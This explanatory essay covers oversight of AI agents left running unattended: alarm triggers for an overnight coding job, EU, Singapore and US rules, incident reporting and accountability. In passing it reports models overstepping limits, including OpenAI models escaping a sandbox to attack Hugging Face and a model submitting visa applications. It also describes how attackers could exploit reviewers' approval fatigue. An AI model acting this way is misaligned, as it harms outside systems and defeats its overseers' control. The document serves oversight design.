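Suppose the developer leaves an agent with ten billing fixes, including the tax repair. It works in a sandbox with a copy of the code and no live passwords, and it may edit only the tax and discount code. She expects about 1,000 actions, six hours of work and $80 of model use. The alerting software can delay the six o'clock invoices until nine. Her triggers might look like this:

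| Trigger | Limit for this job | What the system does at once | When a person hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible or out-of-scope action | Any upload, or any edit outside the tax and discount code | Blocks it and has the agent set the task aside | In the morning |
| Repeated denials | 3 in a row or 20 in total | Pauses the run | In the morning |
| Money or time | $160 or 12 hours | Saves the work and ends the run | In the morning |
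| Lack of progress | 5 failed attempts at one task | Has the agent move to an unrelated task | In the morning |
| Unusual trajectory | An attempt to get around a limit | Pauses the run and revokes its access | At once if data may have left the sandbox, otherwise in the morning |
| The agent's own doubt | Any unclear choice that affects what customers pay | Sets aside that task and those that depend on it | In the morning |
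| Outside deadline | A fault in the six o'clock invoices | Delays them until nine | At once if the delay fails, otherwise at eight |

Most of these alarms can wait until morning because pausing the run has already stopped the danger, and waking the developer would only get it going again sooner. If a disturbed night costs the shop $100 in lost sleep and slow work the next day, saving six hours of agent time worth $20 an hour would just about justify waking her. But she may not be able to fix the problem at three in the morning, so waiting is the better default, provided the alarm isn't a sign of something worse.

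A leaked password is different, because anyone who has it can keep using it after the agent has stopped. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm about a leak on one night in 100 and detects a real leak on one night in 1,000, so about 9% of its alerts are real. If a quick response would prevent a $10,000 loss and the developer handles 90% of real leaks correctly, a $100 call is worthwhile when the chance of a real leak is above 1.1%. Since 9% is well above that, she should let this alert wake her, which it would do about once every three months.

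The numbers are guesses until the triggers have run for a while. After a month, the developer can check which triggers stopped harmless work and read a few runs that set off none to look for problems they missed. Jarmak also advises testing the route with a real rejection. Before relying on it, the developer can set off the leak alert herself one evening, answer the call and check that the agent has stopped.

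## What laws and company rules require of human oversight

The developer at the online shop chose her own triggers, and hardly any law would have required them. Rules on human oversight can require that a person is present when an agent acts, that a person can step in, or that somebody has shown that stepping in works. The testers Anthropic hired to answer permission prompts were present and could refuse any command, but they approved 86% of the dangerous ones. All of their sessions would have met a rule that required only presence or only the power to refuse.

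### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU or puts one into service there, wherever the company is based (text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its article on human oversight, Article 14, applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that make these systems, to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. The provider builds these measures into the system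 or identifies measures that the deployer, the organization using the system, must carry out.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system has to enable its overseers to do. The right-hand column applies each item to a run that nobody is watching:

| Clause | What the overseer has to be able to do | What this takes overnight |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice faults | An alarm, or a log that somebody reads in time |
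| 4(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | Little at night, but a lot of care in the morning |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Enough of a record to explain the night's decisions |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Effects that a person can still reverse at nine |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | A person who answers, or an automatic trigger |

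These clauses require that someone be able to intervene, but not that anyone be present while the system runs. They apply "as appropriate and proportionate" and set no response time. A company could therefore probably leave a high-risk system running overnight if an alarm reached somebody who could stop it. Leaving it running with a stop button but nobody awake to press it would be much harder to defend.

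Only paragraph 5 requires people to act every time. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Two people can still miss most wrong matches if neither pays close attention. If each caught wrong matches as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, and their errors were independent, the pair would stop about 25% of wrong matches.

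Clause 4(b) is unusual for a law because it names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address bias caused by the design of the system and the context in which people use it. They also argue that a duty to enable awareness is difficult to enforce. A provider might satisfy the clause with an on-screen warning, but older research found that instructions did not prevent automation bias. The number of cases each reviewer gets per hour probably matters more than the warning, and the deployer sets that number.

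Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure whether oversight works. It sets no minimum rate for catching problems and requires no test of how long a shutdown takes. A technical standard might add such details. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refers to a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development in December 2025.

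### Do coding agents fall under it?

A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and policing, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery. Annex III doesn't list software development, so Article 14 almost certainly doesn't cover an agent that fixes the online shop's tax software, whether or not anyone watches it. Article 14 would apply if the shop had an agent rank job applicants overnight, even though that agent might do less damage than one that edits the billing system.

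The 2026 amendments also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only for automation, convenience or user assistance don't count. So a general coding agent would normally stay outside the high-risk rules, even if a customer used it on a factory robot's control software. The robot's maker would still have to meet the safety rules for the robot.

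The Act can apply to a system that a company uses only internally, because it treats the company's own use as putting the system into service. But it exempts research and testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is therefore unclear how much of the Act would apply to an evaluation like the one in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, since that test was meant to stay inside a sandbox but didn't.

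One duty does apply to ordinary coding agents. The Act used to require every provider and deployer to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Since the amendments, they have to take measures to support that knowledge. A European version of the online shop would have to give its developer some help in learning what the agent can and can't do, but the law wouldn't specify who should read the agent's changes.

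Article 14 doesn't apply to anyone yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers rushed through amendments to postpone the rules before that date, and the amendments took effect on 27 July. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the amending regulation, compliance was harder than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

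### Singapore's checkpoints

Guidance on AI agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, calls on organizations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists the four triggers for approval in this guidance: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits that the user has set.

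This guidance requires a person to be present only for selected actions. It fits an unattended run fairly well, since the agent can work alone until it reaches a checkpoint. The developer's triggers for the billing job cover all four categories. The main difference is that while she sleeps, most of her triggers block the action or pause the run instead of waiting for approval.

The *Consensus* assumes that people can't approve every action an agent takes during a long run. Its principle of human oversight allows for approval at checkpoints, live monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues find that several companies have arrived at similar designs. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, refuses some high-risk tasks and has a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email.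 Watch mode requires the user to supervise actively, so tasks on those sites can't run unattended overnight.

Asking a person to approve every action is reportedly "already showing strain". In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of this approach. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Google DeepMind has warned that attackers might cause approval fatigue on purpose, or show a reviewer a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. If so, a rule requiring approval of every action could make it easier for attackers to hide a harmful request among many harmless ones.

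The *Consensus* recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible, but an agent's record doesn't show whether the oversight works. An agent may complete 1,000 actions without harm even if its reviewer approves every one unread. A company that relaxes approval because of such a record should separately test whether the remaining checks catch problems.

None of this is binding. The *Consensus* describes itself as a scientific document rather than a policy, and Singapore's framework is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues leave out agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue the wrong goals.

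### The American accord

The United States has relied on promises from the largest AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow their makers' intentions, during both training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
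2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. The companies promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for the technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will also "aim to" convene the board committee by then.

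The accord goes further than Article 14 by requiring an outsider to judge whether the controls work. But the promise covers controls in general, so a company could meet it with automatic monitoring alone. None of the four layers requires a person to approve an agent's actions or read its changes.

The accord appears to cover some unattended work inside the six companies. It applies to training as well as deployment, and its promise about unintended access describes almost exactly what went wrong in OpenAI's evaluations. It doesn't cover a customer that leaves one of these companies' agents running on its own code, as the online shop does.

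The accord's weak point is enforcement. It creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. The standards due in January are also internal, so the six companies could each define the minimum differently.

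### Duties to report incidents

A duty to report is useful only if someone notices the incident, as the long delays at OpenAI show.

In October 2026, the US task force took its first action, telling AI companies to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this to a case at Anthropic in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model under test had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the accompanying warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

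The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies sign voluntarily, has exact deadlines. In the version of July 2025, makers of the most capable models promise a first report within these limits:

| Serious incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
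| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The European code's five-day deadline starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 29 days after recording the incident. The code didn't govern that email, but a similar deadline would have required it 24 days sooner. It would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident.

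A deadline of this kind also rewards companies that never read their logs, because they never become aware of anything to report. A reporting duty therefore needs an accompanying monitoring duty that limits how long a log may go unread. Reports under the code go to regulators, so an organization whose systems an agent has entered might still find out late. That organization usually has the most to gain from an early warning, because it can change its passwords.

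### Who answers for a change nobody read

Suppose the agent's tax fix passes every test, goes into the shop's code without anyone reading it, and overcharges 1,200 customers. They will complain to the shop, which can't pass the complaints on to the agent. The shop's own record may show the developer's name because the agent used her account, but it doesn't show whether she had agreed to answer for code she had never seen.

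A company could require a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. That would make someone responsible for each change, but it would take a lot of time. The business software company that He and colleagues studied handled about 7,000 pull requests a month. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 1,170 hours, or the full working time of about seven engineers. If the company didn't free that time, its senior engineers would end up approving changes they hadn't read. The rule makes more sense for a short list of dangerous changes, such as those to payments.

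For the remaining changes, someone can sign off on the decision to accept them unread. At the online shop, that person would be responsible for the limits on what the agent may touch, the tests a change must pass, the list of code that a person always reads, and the triggers that stop a run. These controls are few enough to check properly, but the person who signs also needs the power to alter them. Otherwise she takes the blame for a system other people designed, and they have little reason to improve it.

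Responsibility is harder to assign when several organizations are involved. Bengio and colleagues make developers responsible for building ways for agents to pause and ask, and deployers responsible for choosing when to use them. If one agent hands work to others, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep oversight coherent across the chain. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that some failures arise between different organizations' agents, outside the controls of any single organization. If the shop's agent accepts a wrong tax rate from a supplier's agent, each company may have followed its own rules. Insurers could eventually price such failures, but Bengio and colleagues consider the methods immature.

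### Should the law require approval?

Anthropic argues that it is too early for governments to prescribe specific forms of oversight. It says that requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this position, because an agent that stops for approval at every command is a worse product. But its testers' low catch rate supports the argument, as do independent surveys finding that people habitually approve actions without reading them.

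The argument for replacing approval with monitoring is strongest for software. Anthropic itself notes that people can test, compare and review code before releasing it, and that the change may be slower where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. A wrong drug dose can harm a patient before anyone reviews it. A law for all agents based only on programmers' experience could remove approval where it is still the best check available.

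It is also hard to verify from outside whether a person was "in a position to intervene", whereas an approval leaves a record of who gave it and when. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from its business customers into one session or see a review that happens later in a customer's own systems, and a regulator would know even less. When Anthropic used its model to classify whether a person was involved in an action, the results sometimes showed involvement where there was none, so the 73% share it reported is an upper limit.

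That record is the best argument for keeping an answerable person. Someone who has to explain a decision afterwards has a reason to ask questions beforehand, and an injured customer or an investigator has somebody to ask. A catch rate can't replace that person, because an average doesn't explain why one harmful action went through. But a person can answer for a run without having approved each action in it, as a factory manager answers for products she never inspected. The dispute is smaller than it seems if the law requires a named person for each run, approval for only a few kinds of action, and evidence that the checks work.

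Such evidence is fairly easy to define. To show with 95% confidence that a check catches at least 90% of dangerous actions, a company could plant 29 harmless imitations of them, all of which the check would have to catch. A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would have about a 1 in 400 chance of catching the first three. The company could also test its shutdowns by setting off an alarm at three in the morning and recording how long the agent takes to stop.

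Companies would soon learn to pass these tests. A reviewer who expects a drill pays more attention than usual, and a company that writes its own test cases can make them easy to spot. Someone outside the company would therefore have to choose the cases and decide when to use them. The auditors whom the six American companies promised to hire could do this if their contracts let them test the controls as well as read about them.
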